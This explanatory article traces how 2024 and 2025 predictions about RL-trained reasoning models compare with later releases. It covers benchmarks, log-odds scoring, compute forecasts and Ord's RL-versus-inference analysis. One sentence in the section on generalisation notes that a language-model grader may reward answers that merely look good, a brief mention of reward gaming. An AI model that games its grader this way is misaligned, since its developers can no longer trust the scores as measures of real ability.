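# How 2024 and 2025 predictions about reasoning models compared with later releases

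## What reasoning models are and how their progress is measured

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely known one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1's accuracy kept rising with more training and with more time to think. Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek soon released their own reasoning models. Some developers and analysts predicted that the new method of training these models would keep producing fast gains. Others expected progress to slow after an early period in which small increases in spending greatly improved the models' abilities. Checking those predictions requires some knowledge of how developers train these models and what the test scores measure.

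### From pretraining to long chains of thought

Training starts with pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts a neural network's parameters to make it better at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has learned a great deal of mathematics and code, but it has had no practice at working through a hard problem to a correct answer. It gets that practice in a later stage, reinforcement learning (RL), in which it tries tasks and an algorithm adjusts it towards the attempts that score well.

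DeepSeek published its recipe in unusual detail. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, a model that the company made from its base model by RL alone. For each question the model wrote 16 separate attempts. A program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, and it ran computer code against a set of test cases. Correct attempts earned a reward, as did attempts that marked off the working from the answer in the required format. Nobody graded the working itself. The algorithm then compared the reward $r_i$ of each attempt with the rewards of the whole group:

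$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training made attempts with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative $A_i$ less probable. If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and earn 1, while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right attempt then gets an $A_i$ of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. This kind of RL therefore depends on problems that the model solves some of the time. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the peer-reviewed version of the work, lists the ingredients as hard questions, a reliable checker and enough computation.

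R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its accuracy on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew steadily longer, though DeepSeek did not reward length. The model increasingly checked its own steps and tried other approaches, which takes more tokens. Reasoning models continue to do this after training, so each answer takes more computation than a short reply from an ordinary language model.

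### Three sources of improvement

A new model can beat an older one because its developer used more compute for pretraining or RL, or because the model uses more compute for each answer (inference compute). Developers measure all three in FLOP (single arithmetic operations) or in hours of graphics chip use. Better data and better algorithms also raise scores without extra compute.

A benchmark score reflects both the trained model and the work done when answering. On AIME 2024, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one answer per problem, 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and 93% when a separate scoring function ranked 1,000 answers. The trained model was the same each time, so the 19-point gain from the first score to the last came from generating more answers and selecting among them.

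Even the record of a single training run does not isolate the effect of RL compute. At step 8,200 of R1-Zero's run, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point. On a chart of accuracy against training steps, the jump would look like the result of more RL, but much of it may have come from letting the model reason for longer.

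In 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI tried to separate the sources of reasoning models' gains by estimating how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. It estimated that GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed about nine times as much to match o1 on a test of science questions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet allowed a finer comparison because users can run the same model with or without extended thinking, which multiplied its output by 10 to 20. Epoch AI estimated that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally to a total gain worth roughly ten times the pretraining compute, with a plausible range of 1 to 100 times. The split assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added, which Epoch AI calls debatable. Outsiders can rarely do better, since most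 developers publish neither their RL compute nor what else they changed between releases. OpenAI's training charts for o1 and o3 give only relative amounts of compute.

### Logarithmic scales and log-odds

Those charts, like most in the field, have a logarithmic axis for compute, on which each equal step multiplies the compute by ten, or one order of magnitude. An imaginary model that scores 30% after one unit of RL compute and gains 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase would score 40% at 10 units, 50% at 100 and 60% at 1,000. These points form a straight line on the chart, but the first 10-point gain took 9 extra units of compute and the third took 900. It is therefore correct to describe the same chart as showing either steady progress or sharply diminishing returns.

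The 10 points are the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. How fast scores rise also depends on how quickly the developer adds compute. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that total compute in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold every 20 months. If a developer managed a tenfold increase every four months, its scores would rise five times as fast with the same gain per increase.

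Percentage scores also distort measured progress, because no straight-line trend can continue past 100%. *A benchmark is a sensor*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explains that questions of similar difficulty separate models well only when the models' ability is close to that difficulty. Models far below that level fail nearly every question, even if one is much better than another, while models far above it already answer nearly all of them correctly.

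Log-odds correct for this. If a model answers a share $p$ of the questions correctly, its odds are $p/(1-p)$, and its log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. In the following invented example, each tenfold increase in compute triples the odds.

| Compute | Odds (right : wrong) | Score | Gain in points | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 : 27 | 3.6% | – | −3.30 |
| 10 | 1 : 9 | 10% | 6.4 | −2.20 |
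| 100 | 1 : 3 | 25% | 15 | −1.10 |
| 1,000 | 1 : 1 | 50% | 25 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 3 : 1 | 75% | 25 | 1.10 |
| 100,000 | 9 : 1 | 90% | 15 | 2.20 |
| 1,000,000 | 27 : 1 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 3.30 |

The log-odds rise by 1.10 in every row, but someone looking only at the percentages would see progress speed up in the first half and slow down in the second. Similarly, the steps between o1's three AIME scores, from 74% to 83% and from 83% to 93%, are almost equal in points, but the first multiplies the odds by 1.7 and the second by 2.7.

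The log-odds correction is less reliable near 0% and 100%, where a few questions can change the log-odds a lot, so chance and faulty questions have more effect. Equal steps in log-odds are also not equal steps in ability, as the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out. If a contestant's chance of outscoring a rival rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the two steps are equal in log-odds, but the contestant may not have gained the same amount of mathematical skill each time.

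### The benchmarks and indices

AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, has two papers a year with 15 problems each, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) found strong signs that the 2024 problems, which are widely available online, had leaked into the training of leading models. With only 30 problems a year, each is worth 3.3 points, and a score of 90% has a margin of error of about five points either way, even with four attempts at each problem. Only the final answer counts, so a model can get full marks on a problem by guessing from a pattern.

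GPQA Diamond consists of 198 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which specialists wrote so that a web search would not reveal the answers. Experts in the field scored 65% on the larger set from which these questions come, and skilled outsiders with web access scored 34%, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Pure guessing scores 25%, so log-odds should be measured from that baseline. GPT-4's early score of 39% is equivalent to knowing about 19% of the answers and guessing the rest. The benchmark has since saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish models. The highest score in Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* is 96.3%, or about seven wrong answers, and Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models (*GPQA Diamond*).

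SWE-bench Verified tests programming. A model receives a real bug report from one of 12 open-source Python projects and must change the code so that hidden tests pass. Brand and Denain note in their review for Epoch AI that most of the 500 tasks are simple bug fixes in well-known projects. Engineers audited 138 tasks that o3 had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, according to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Every leading model that OpenAI probed could also reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts from memory. Scores also depend on the test setup, including the scaffold, which is the software that gives a model tools and runs its commands. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores rose significantly in February 2026 after Epoch AI improved its scaffold, environments and token limits. Developers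 have also reported results on different numbers of tasks, including 477, 489 and all 500.

FrontierMath contains 338 unpublished or mostly unpublished problems that typically take a research mathematician several hours. Models may run Python code to solve them. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, released a second version on 12 June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Scores from before and after that date are therefore not directly comparable. OpenAI funded the benchmark, owns 300 of the original questions and can see the solutions to all but a holdout set of 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*.

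Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from more than 100 academic subjects. Epoch AI explains that its makers kept only questions that the leading models of the time had answered incorrectly, which guaranteed low scores at the start and makes the early climb look steeper. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes how the makers removed questions that a model could easily look up, but access to a search engine still changes what the exam tests, so results with and without tools need to be reported separately.

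ARC-AGI is a series of three tests of how well a solver handles unfamiliar tasks. The first, from 2019, consists of puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few example grids. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series, kept that format for ARC-AGI-2 but designed the new puzzles to resist brute-force search. Its *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the third version, which replaces the puzzles with small interactive games that have no instructions or stated goal. A high score on one version does not imply a high score on the next, so an "ARC-AGI score" needs a version number to be useful for tracking progress.

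METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a different measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a skilled person, mostly by timing people as they work, and then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success according to the curve, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it has an 80% chance. Both refer to human working time, and a model usually finishes much sooner. The estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Correcting a single modelling mistake later lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). Long tasks are scarce, and METR's *Task-Completion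 Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The tasks are also tidier than most paid work because each is self-contained and a program can grade it.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, according to Epoch AI. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model $m$ a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$, and choose the numbers that best fit the known scores under the formula

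$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that turns log-odds back into a percentage. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The index is in effect the log-odds correction applied to many tests at once, and it can compare models that never took the same test. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) notes. A single number hides specialisation: Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than the fit predicted and worse on a test of locating photographs. Leaked problems and changed test setups in the underlying benchmarks also pass into the index.

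### The releases, 2024 to 2026

The table lists the main models by month of release. "By" means the model appeared no later than the month given. Several of the 2026 dates come from *GPQA Diamond*, a leaderboard from There's AI For That that gives dates for developers' own results.

| Date | Model (developer) |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) |
| December 2024 | o1 (OpenAI); OpenAI also announced o3 |
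| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek), an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download its parameters |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) |
| March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) |
| April 2025 | o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 (xAI) |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI, open-weight); Gemini 3 Pro (Google); Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) |
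| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic); GPT-5.3-Codex (OpenAI); Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 (OpenAI) |
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic); GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) |
| By May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) |
| By September 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI); Grok 4.6 (xAI) |
| By November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |

Scores for these models are plentiful, but figures for their training compute are rare. Capability can improve rapidly despite a poor return on RL compute if developers add compute fast enough or improve something else. It can also improve slowly despite a good return if they add little compute. Whether capability kept pace with the predictions is therefore a separate question from how much it improved with each tenfold increase in RL compute.

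## What developers and analysts predicted after o1 and o3

OpenAI was cautious in its first statement about the future of RL scaling. In September 2024, it reported that o1 improved steadily with more RL compute, that the constraints on scaling RL "differ substantially" from those on pretraining, and that it was still investigating them. It promised improved versions without giving dates or targets. The model's researchers were similarly cautious in an interview with the investment firm Sequoia Capital. They thought that combining more training with more thinking time raised the limit of what AI could do, but acknowledged that the path ahead was unclear.

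### The pace from o1 to o3

Expectations rose sharply when OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz collected the scores and OpenAI staff's reactions in *o3, Oh My*. o3 scored 25% on FrontierMath, up from about 2% for earlier models, and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, up from 78% for o1. Its estimated rating on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, was above 2,700, about level with the 175th-best human competitor. OpenAI had reported a rating of 1,673 for o1 in September. The OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese attributed the improvement to "further scaling up reinforcement learning".

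Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's new o3 'reasoning' models begin the 'next phase'*, noted that a month before o3 the industry had been debating whether bigger models and more data still brought predictable gains. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* described an industry "beginning to climb its next hill" as pretraining on internet text brought smaller gains. Noam Brown, one of the OpenAI researchers behind o1, wrote that "we have every reason to believe this trajectory will continue". His colleague Jason Wei took the three months between o1 and o3 as a sign that RL would improve models "way faster" than pretraining, which had taken one or two years to produce each new model.

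Brown did not say what the trajectory measured, and the size of the gain depends on the benchmark. The increase from 2% to 25% on FrontierMath multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 16, while the improvement from o1 to o3 on GPQA Diamond multiplied them by only about 2, after correcting for guessing. A fair test of Brown's claim would follow one benchmark across several releases, before it saturates, and check whether similar gains in log-odds recur every few months.

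The three-month gap between the o1 and o3 announcements also needs qualification. David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher known online as Davidad, pointed out that OpenAI had finished safety-testing o1 before announcing it, but announced o3 before safety testing began. Zvi estimated the real gap at four to five months. OpenAI released o3 to the public about four months after the full o1 and seven months after o1-preview.

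Zvi also expected an equal jump from o3 to a future o4 to take substantially longer, unless o3 itself sped up the research. Some of o3's results had depended on spending over $1,000 on a single task, and few questions are worth ten times that. The method was also new, so researchers were still finding the easy improvements. On the day of the launch, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it "truly strange" that people would be able to buy "marginally more performance for exponentially more money".

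The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO says merging LLM scaling and reasoning may bring "new scientific knowledge"* reports two predictions Altman made early in 2025. He said that OpenAI's first reasoning model ranked around millionth among competitive programmers, that o3 ranked 175th, and that an internal model had reached about 50th. "Maybe we'll hit number one by the end of this year," he added. This prediction is easy to check, but it covers only competitive programming, where a program can grade every answer. Altman also expected the first signs of new scientific knowledge from "the next two orders of magnitude", by combining reasoning with a much bigger pretrained model, so his second prediction concerns pretraining as much as RL.

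In 2024, Aidan McLaughlin, whom OpenAI lists among o3's contributors, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. These problems are among the most famous open problems in mathematics. The forecast appears in the collection *2025 in AI predictions*.

In its o3 release post of 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) made its own claim about scaling more explicit, stating that large-scale RL followed the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining. The company had increased both training compute and inference compute by another order of magnitude and could "still see clear performance gains". Because both had increased, the gains do not show how much RL compute contributed on its own. OpenAI did report that o3 beat o1 at equal cost and response time, so longer answers cannot explain the whole gain. Better training data or a better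 base model might explain part of the rest.

### Cheap early gains

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the rapid progress to increases in spending from a low base. RL for reasoning was new, so every company was "very early on the scaling curve" and spent little on it. "Spending $1M instead of $0.1M is enough to get huge gains," he wrote. He said companies were working to raise that spending to "hundreds of millions and billions".

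The argument depends on the first tenfold increases being cheap. A large company that starts at $0.1 million can afford several in quick succession. But only three tenfold increases separate $1 million from $1 billion, and each one after that requires a much larger budget.

Amodei called this a "crossover point" at which several companies could build good reasoning models if they started from a strong pretrained one. He said this would "rapidly cease to be true" as everyone moved up the scaling curve. The conclusion suited the essay's purpose of defending US controls on chip exports to China, which people had questioned after DeepSeek's cheap success. Still, Amodei ran one of the few companies with private data on RL scaling, so his account of where spending was heading is stronger evidence than an outsider's guess.

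Later evidence could support one part of Amodei's account and contradict another. If companies spent hundreds of millions of dollars on RL and got little for it, he would have been right about budgets but wrong about the value of going further up the curve. If small companies kept matching large ones, that would count against his claim about a crossover point, even if returns stayed high.

On 28 February 2025, Epoch AI researcher Matthew Barnett also predicted "much better results soon" in *The promise of reasoning models*, as companies raised their RL budgets by a few orders of magnitude. Barnett based this on colleague Ege Erdil's estimate that DeepSeek had spent only about $1 million on R1's RL stage, when leading companies often spent tens of millions on pretraining a single model. Barnett expected superhuman results only in particular domains, chiefly abstract problems whose answers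 are easy to check, and thought that most economically valuable work would remain hard to automate.

In June 2025, SemiAnalysis' *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* reported that AI companies generally still spent little on RL compared with pretraining, and asked what was stopping them from spending equally on both.

### When RL compute would reach the frontier

OpenAI raised training compute tenfold between o1 and o3, which it released four months apart. In May 2025, Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, asked how long such rapid growth could last. He concluded that the tenfold figure almost certainly referred to reinforcement learning (RL) compute rather than total training compute. On OpenAI's chart, the earliest version of o1 used one ten-thousandth as much compute as o3 and still scored about 25% on AIME, which would be unlikely if the chart showed total compute.

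Josh You reasoned that if RL compute kept growing tenfold every few months, it would soon match the total compute of the largest training runs, "perhaps within a year". After that, it could grow only as fast as those runs, about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow as well.

The date follows from a few numbers. OpenAI has not published o1's RL compute, so You took DeepSeek-R1, which had similar scores, as a rough guide. Its RL stage used an estimated $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The largest runs exceeded $10^{26}$ FLOP, and The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* gives xAI's Grok 3 as an example. The gap was a factor of about 167, or in orders of magnitude:

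$$\log_{10}\frac{10^{26}}{6 \times 10^{23}} \approx 2.22$$

RL compute that grows tenfold every four months gains 0.25 orders of magnitude a month. A frontier that grows fourfold a year gains $\log_{10}(4)/12 \approx 0.05$. The time until they meet is therefore

$$t = \frac{2.22}{0.25 - 0.05} \approx 11 \text{ months}$$

Both would then stand at about $3.6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP. Counting from May 2025, that would happen around April 2026.

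The answer depends on both the growth rate and the starting point. If o1 used as much RL compute as R1, o3 used ten times as much, and the calculation should start from $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. The table shows the months to the meeting point for both starting points. The three-to-five-month range comes from Josh You, and seven months is the time from o1-preview to o3.

| Time for RL compute to grow tenfold | Months from $6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | Months from $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP |
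|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | 4 |
| 4 months | 11 | 6 |
| 5 months | 15 | 8 |
| 7 months | 24 | 13 |

The meeting point would come a little sooner, because developers also need compute for pretraining. If RL can take at most half of a run's compute, the meeting point would come after nine and a half months instead of eleven.

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, also started from a much higher figure. In *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), published the same month, he guessed that o3's RL stage had already used about as much chip time as GPT-4's pretraining. If so, companies could increase RL compute roughly 30-fold with the chips they had at the time. At a tenfold increase every four months, they would reach that limit in six or seven months.

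Once RL compute caught up with the frontier, it would take 20 months rather than four to grow tenfold, so scores would rise only a fifth as fast even if each tenfold increase still raised them by as much as before. You's forecast therefore does not depend on diminishing returns on RL compute. Slower progress in 2026 would support the forecast only if RL compute had caught up by then.

Josh You listed several reasons to doubt how far RL would scale. Developers might run out of suitable problems, and nobody knew how well the training would carry over to domains less clear-cut than mathematics and code. Developers also need to run many experiments to find good problems and ways of rewarding answers, and the compute figure for the main training run leaves these out. If that overhead persisted, RL might not scale as far as expected. The starting figures were also uncertain, because some small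 models had reached good scores with very little RL after first imitating the output of other reasoning models. A high score is therefore weak evidence of how much RL compute was used.

Another of You's caveats was that better data and algorithms might have produced most of the gains so far, and that these improvements could continue after compute growth slowed. Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, guessed that on practical tasks such as programming, better algorithms had the same effect as multiplying compute by about 4.5 every year. Training compute was also growing 3.5-fold a year, so the combined effect was about 16-fold a year, or tenfold every ten months. Amodei had guessed that improvements in algorithms and hardware were worth about fourfold a year. If they were right, progress after the meeting point would slow much less than the compute figures alone imply.

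Greenblatt expected at least two or three more tenfold increases in RL compute to keep bringing steady gains, though he agreed that progress might slow once RL had used up the available compute. Josh You thought it very likely that models would improve beyond o3, partly because the insiders who sounded confident had seen early versions of the next models.

### Doubts about generalisation and training problems

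Much of this optimism rested on mathematics and programming. In OpenAI's blind comparisons, people strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for coding, data analysis and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. Altman said in early 2025 that a model trained in the new way "doesn't get better at everything", according to The Decoder. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, wrote when o3 appeared that o1 was "not a general purpose reasoner" and worked only where developers could produce plenty of extra training data. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, called o3 a big milestone but said it still failed a "fair number" of simple tasks, Goldman reported.

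80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes one reason why people in the industry hoped that RL on checkable problems would also improve messier work. Developers had earlier trained language models to follow instructions, and the skill had carried over to nearly everything that users asked for.

The essayist Gwern Branwen thought it was also possible that o1's training method would raise benchmark scores once, after which progress would return to its normal rate. In a comment on the January 2025 LessWrong post *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, Branwen compared the method to RLHF, an earlier method that trains models on human ratings of their answers. Branwen thought a one-time gain could not be ruled out until there was evidence of "real far transfer", meaning gains on tasks very different from the training problems.

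In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, an essay from the spring of 2025, AI policy researcher Helen Toner asked where else, besides mathematics and code, developers could grade answers automatically, and how much a model trained on those tasks would improve at everything else. She argued that rapid progress needed a good outcome on at least one of these questions. Developers could train models directly on each field if automatic grading worked in many of them, or, if generalisation was strong, keep training on mathematics and code and get the other abilities without extra work.

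Some questions have a definite right answer but are still hard to grade automatically. For example, someone has to run an experiment to find out whether a chemical reaction will produce a certain substance. A program can easily check whether a poem follows a list of formal rules, even though there is no single right answer. Developers can also have another language model grade the work, which extends RL to almost any subject, but the grader may reward answers that merely look good. Toner saw no way to know in advance where this would work.

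Outsiders also can't easily tell which of Toner's questions a new result helps answer. OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, seemed to show that reasoning could extend beyond mathematics and code. But OpenAI had trained it by RL on purpose-built browsing tasks. Its success could have come mostly from those tasks, or from general skills that the underlying model, o3, had already learned. Toner guessed that developers would automate grading in only a small share of useful fields, but that models would generalise well enough to learn many others from small, hand-made sets of examples.

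The supply of training problems was a separate worry, one that grows as models improve. In the kind of RL that DeepSeek used, a problem that the model always solves provides no training signal, so a better model needs harder problems. Redwood Research called the number of useful RL environments, which are tasks with a setting to work in and a way to score the result, the current limit on RL scaling. Greenblatt expected companies to expand the supply quickly. Human labour would limit that growth if companies mostly paid people to build environments, but the supply could keep pace with compute if AI models or simple programs generated them. Greenblatt also left open whether RL only brought out abilities that the pretrained model already had, in which case the gains might stop even with an endless supply of problems.

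Branwen described one way around the shortage. When o1 found a right answer, OpenAI could remove the dead ends from its reasoning and train o3 on what remained. o3 could then solve harder problems and produce training data for its successor. The method still needs a way to recognise a right answer, so it helps most in the fields where RL already works well.

### What would count for or against each prediction

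| Claim | Made by | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|
| More RL compute keeps raising scores | OpenAI, September 2024, and OpenAI, April 2025; Greenblatt, May 2025, for two or three more orders of magnitude | Scores keep rising with each tenfold increase when the base model and answer length stay the same | Scores level off under the same conditions, on tests that are not saturated |
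| The pace from o1 to o3 continues | Brown and Wei, December 2024 | Jumps of similar size every three to five months | Smaller jumps, or a year or more between them |
| An OpenAI model may become the top competitive programmer by the end of 2025 | Altman, early 2025 | First place against the best human programmers by then | No such result by then |
| RL spending rises to hundreds of millions of dollars or more | Amodei, January 2025 | RL stages of about $10^{26}$ FLOP or more | RL stages that remain far smaller |
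| Fewer companies can build competitive reasoning models as spending rises | Amodei, January 2025 | A growing gap between the biggest spenders and the rest | Models with small RL budgets that keep up |
| RL compute reaches the frontier within about a year, then grows about fourfold a year | You, May 2025 | RL takes a large share of the biggest runs by mid-2026, and its growth then slows | RL remains a small share, or still grows tenfold every few months after mid-2026 |
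| Progress may slow after RL compute reaches the frontier | You, May 2025 | Slower growth in the ECI or time horizons after that point | Equal or faster growth after that point |
| Gains may stay close to the tasks used in training | Marcus, December 2024; Branwen, January 2025 | Little improvement on tasks unlike those in training | Large improvement on such tasks |
| A shortage of good problems may hold back RL | You and Greenblatt, May 2025 | Developers have spare compute but too few useful problems | The supply of useful problems grows as fast as RL compute |

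## From o1 to o3 to GPT-5: the gain from each tenfold increase in training

OpenAI has published charts of how o1 and o3 improved with more RL compute. The charts cover one benchmark, AIME, and give compute only in relative units, but they are enough to estimate roughly how much each tenfold increase raised the score. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI published scores but no training chart, so the gain from its RL compute is much harder to estimate.

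### The o1 and o3 training charts

OpenAI's o1 announcement contained two plots of AIME accuracy, with one answer per problem, against compute on a logarithmic scale. The left plot shows accuracy as RL compute increases during o1's training, and the right plot shows accuracy as the model uses more inference compute to think for longer. In both plots, the points lie close to a straight line.

OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes of its o1 charts. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (20 October 2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, concluded that each chart spans almost exactly a hundredfold increase in compute. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a revised version from November, includes a labelled copy of the charts that confirms this. Over that range, o1's accuracy rose from about 33% to 66% with more RL, and from about 20% to 80% with more thinking.

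The o3 launch video in April 2025 included a longer training chart, which used a different version of AIME. It shows o1's progress over three orders of magnitude of RL compute and o3's over one more. Accuracy rose from about 26% to 88% over the ten-thousandfold range. In Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?*, Josh You worked out that the last tenfold step referred to RL compute, not total training compute.

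The return per order of magnitude is the gain divided by the number of tenfold increases. For a score that rises from $p_1$ to $p_2$ while compute rises from $C_1$ to $C_2$, the return in log-odds is

$$\frac{\ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}}{\log_{10}(C_2/C_1)}$$

On the o3 chart, the log-odds rise from −1.05 (26%) to 1.99 (88%), a gain of 3.04 over four tenfold increases in training, or 0.76 for each.

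| Chart | Increase in compute | AIME score | Points per tenfold increase | Log-odds per tenfold increase | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, RL compute | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 | 0.69 | 2.0 |
| o1 and o3, RL compute | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 | 0.76 | 2.1 |
| o1, inference compute | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 | 1.39 | 4.0 |

Each tenfold increase in RL compute roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer, while each tenfold increase in inference compute quadrupled them. The return on RL showed no sign of falling between o1 and o3. It rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.76, but the rise means little because the problems differ and Ord read the scores off a picture.

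A fifth tenfold increase in training would raise the score from 88% to an impossible 103.5% if it added 15.5 percentage points, but to 94% if it added 0.76 in log-odds.

These figures probably overstate the gain from RL compute alone. o1's answers may have grown longer during training, as R1-Zero's did, and o3 may have had a better base model or better training problems. The charts cover only competition mathematics, where RL works unusually well, and Ord knew of no RL training curves from OpenAI for any other benchmark.

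### RL compared with longer thinking

Ord's main argument compares the two o1 plots. The RL line climbs about half as steeply as the inference line, so RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude to bring the same gain. Doubling the number of orders of magnitude squares the multiplier. If an $I$-fold increase in inference compute brings a certain gain, the increase in RL compute that brings the same gain is

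$$R = I^2$$

A tenfold increase in RL therefore raises scores about as much as a threefold increase in thinking, and a 10,000-fold increase in RL as much as a 100-fold increase in thinking. The log-odds in the table show the same two-to-one ratio, so the distortion of percentage scores doesn't explain the result.

Ord found the same pattern in other data. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet also climbed from about 20% to 80% on an AIME-style test with 100 times as much thinking, and several families of OpenAI models did so on ARC-AGI-1. This slope is common, but some models level off below 80% and others climb more slowly. For the slower ones, RL would compare less badly with added thinking.

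To estimate the gain from RL, Ord used OpenAI's plots of score against the number of tokens in each answer. o3 matched o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, as the rule predicts for ten times as much RL. This is the best support for the rule, because the plots come from tests of finished models rather than from the training charts. The comparison assumes that RL compute produced the whole improvement. If better data or a better base model helped, a tenfold increase in RL was worth less than a threefold increase in thinking.

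Ord's essay *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, published earlier that month, covers the first step, from an ordinary model to a reasoning model. Epoch AI had switched off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking to separate the effects of training and longer thinking, and had attributed the model's gain about equally to each. But even with extended thinking off, the model's working was about twice as long as its predecessor's, so Epoch AI had counted some of the benefit of longer working as a benefit of training.

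Ord corrected for this by drawing a line through Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different answer lengths. He then measured how far the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell below the line at its own answer length. That distance is the gain from training alone, and the rest of the improvement comes from longer answers. Like Epoch AI, he assumed the newer model started from the older one.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal answer length (points) | Further gain from longer answers (points) | Share from longer answers |
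|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice exam) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The longest answers used up to 30 times as many tokens as the older model's. Training had taught the model to make use of the extra tokens, so it is debatable how much of the gain from longer answers comes from inference compute alone. The costs are easier to separate, because a developer pays for RL once but pays for long answers every time someone uses the model. Ord was concerned that future gains would come mainly from longer answers, which developers have to keep paying for.

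### From a tenfold step to a "GPT-level" jump

Ord also asked how much RL would equal one of the early jumps in the GPT series, such as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In those jumps, each new model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Studies by Andy Jones (2021), on board games, and by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson (2023) suggest that a 100-fold increase in training compute has roughly the same effect as a 1,000-fold increase in inference compute. By the squaring rule, matching that would take a million-fold increase in RL.

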